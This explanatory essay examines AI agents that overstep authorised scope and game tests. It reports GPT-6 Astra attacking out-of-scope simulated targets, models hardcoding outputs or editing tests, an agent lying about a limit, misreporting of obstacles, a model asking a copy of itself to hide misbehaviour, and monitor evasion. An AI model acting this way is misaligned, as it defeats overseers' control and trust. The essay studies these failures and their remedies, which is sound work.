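The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, through simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of a smaller set of runs for the older GPT-5.5. In some runs Astra kept attacking simulated targets after the testers told it that anything not listed as in scope was out of bounds.

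AISI also found that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it, giving reasons such as that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This is stronger evidence than o3's ten answers because Astra recognised the limit before it acted. Neither reason justifies not asking. If the action was harmless, the testers could have approved it, and a rule against everything unlisted forbids an action without having to name it.

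The exercises were simulations that harmed no real system, and OpenAI's standard safeguards weren't in use. AISI noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have caused some of the behaviour, since a model that believes its targets are imaginary may think the limits don't apply. AISI still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions, and it would be risky to rely on an agent to guess correctly when its surroundings are real.

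OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced in late September that it wouldn't, because the model had fallen short in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back for instructions. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. None of these accounts includes figures on how often the model exceeded its authorisation.

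The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it's hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still let it push through obstacles.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two aims can conflict in training. Suppose an agent needs permission to continue. Finishing the task scores 10 points, stopping to ask scores 4, and overstepping scores −20 if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches an overstep with probability d, carrying on scores 10 − 30d on average. When d is 0.25, that is 2.5, so training favours asking. Suppose the developers then decide that the agent gives up too easily and cut the reward for stopping to 1. Training now favours carrying on, even though the penalty for overstepping hasn't changed. The developers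 could fix this by rewarding a justified question more than a lazy stop, but they would need a way to tell the two apart.

This may not be what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

### Score, habit or mistake

Several things could explain why a model acts against an intention it can state. It may be aiming at the score, like the purchasing agent that earned points for any delivered order and aimed at deliveries. It may have no such aim, only a habit that training strengthened, such as looking for the scoring code and editing it. Or it may have misjudged what the user would allow and produced the right answer only when someone asked.

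The last explanation has some support. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems for measuring reward hacking, classes nine of its problems as ambiguous. In some of these, the tests accept only one particular output, which the problem doesn't specify. In others, the tests contradict the problem, for instance by expecting a 0 when the problem calls for positive integers. Models cheated much more often on the ambiguous problems, typically by writing the expected outputs into the program or changing the tests. An agent that had someone to ask could have pointed out that the tests were faulty. Its user might even have preferred a program that passed them.

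That explanation fits the other cases much less well. Someone who wants a faster program doesn't want a false clock reading, and Apollo's agent lied about a limit it had received in plain words. Astra's reasoning is less clear-cut, because an agent that calls an action harmless may have honestly misjudged what its testers would accept. But this agent had already concluded that the action was out of scope, and it didn't check.

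Different explanations predict different behaviour when a tester changes the setup.

| What the tester changes | If the model aims at the score | If it has a habit | If it misjudged the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks beforehand what the user wants | Describes it correctly | Describes it correctly | Describes it wrongly |
| States plainly which methods are off limits | Still cheats if it expects to get away with it | May still cheat, depending on the wording | Stops |
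| Leaves the old trick available but makes it useless for the score | Looks for another trick | Repeats the old one | Depends on what it thinks the user wants |
| Convinces it that nothing depends on the score | Has no reason to cheat | Cheats as before | Cheats as before |

The first two rows are evidence against a simple misunderstanding in the cases from Apollo and AISI, but they don't show whether the models were pursuing an aim or following a habit. A higher rate on tasks with visible scoring code doesn't show this either, because the code could help a model aiming for a high score or could trigger a habit of editing such code. METR's remark that wording affects the rate fits a habit slightly better, but a model aiming for a high score might also use the wording to infer what the graders will notice.

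Experiments on how models come to cheat don't settle the question either. Reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length substantially increases how often they exploit scoring rules, and giving them more room to reason increases it slightly. Instructions and other measures during the test make the behaviour less frequent but don't eliminate it. This training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so it could produce either an aim or a habit.

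Whether a model cheats out of habit or because it is aiming for a high score matters more for choosing a remedy than for the user affected at the time. A developer can weaken a habit by penalising it wherever it appears. If the model is aiming for a high score, penalising the cheating that monitors catch also teaches it which cheating they miss. Penalties may look equally successful in both cases for some time, because the rate of detected cheating falls either way.

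Either way, the model already has the information that a clarifying question would supply. Bensinger described this situation in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", but his genie was a superintelligence, and current models are much less powerful. They also don't necessarily have its fixed, far-reaching goals. A model may ignore a limit in one task and respect it in the next, and even Astra completed no such attack in about seven of ten simulated runs.

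### Whether newer models do better

Cheating hasn't risen or fallen steadily since o3. In the variants of METR's task, Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a year after METR's report on o3, set the record for detected cheating.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. AISI's exercises point the other way, with 29.2 per cent against 6.3. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI was describing its evaluations overall and AISI was measuring one kind of attack with safeguards off. Either finding alone would mislead a buyer about how reliably Astra keeps to its limits.

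GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after holding 6.1 back. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the system card as saying that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. So the later release seems to have made up what 6.1 lost on scope, but not all of what it lost on honest reporting. Omitted obstacles matter for the clarification claim too, because users would often have wanted to hear about them before deciding how to go on.

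GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. His worry is reasonable, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it. In its overview of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its findings about evasion came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade.

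Developers have changed both the models and their surroundings. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment before wider internal use, and monitoring them closely. The company now also requires evidence of alignment while a model is still in training. Isolation and monitoring limit the damage when a model ignores what people meant, but they don't make it more likely to ask for clarification.

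OpenAI has also tried to train the behaviour directly. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes a version of Astra for security researchers that OpenAI trained to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. The safety test for its launch draws on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. A list of authorised targets is easier to train on than the unstated limits of an ordinary request, such as which of a user's files an assistant may delete.

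### The critics' answer

Skeptics of AI risk can accept all of these cases and call them training faults of the sort LeCun expected engineers to find and fix. The rates support them for ordinary work, where a chatbot asked to fix a program usually tries to fix it. o3 cheated in fewer than one in a hundred HCAST runs, and the tasks on which it cheated in every run were unusually easy to exploit. Apollo's tests put the models under pressure, and AISI ran its exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

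They can add that the checks worked. METR and AISI detected the behaviour, and OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public even though the model was better at finishing complex tasks. METR found the overt misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch tendencies that were more dangerous. METR credited the company for not training against the model's written reasoning, since doing so would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

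But METR thought the same evidence could become less reassuring. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reasoning about the test environment. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it says that tests shortly before release cannot rule this out. A falling rate of misbehaviour would then support the critics only if researchers with deep access to the developer's systems could show that the models hadn't become better at hiding it.

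The critics' answer also relies on a different safeguard from the one in the original claim. The model didn't stop to ask about the conflict between its plan and the user's wishes, and in some runs Astra noticed the conflict and carried on. Testers reading transcripts and managers deciding whether to release a product stopped the behaviour. That can work well for a model that testers can examine for months in isolation, but less well for one that acts on its users' accounts before anyone has read what it did.
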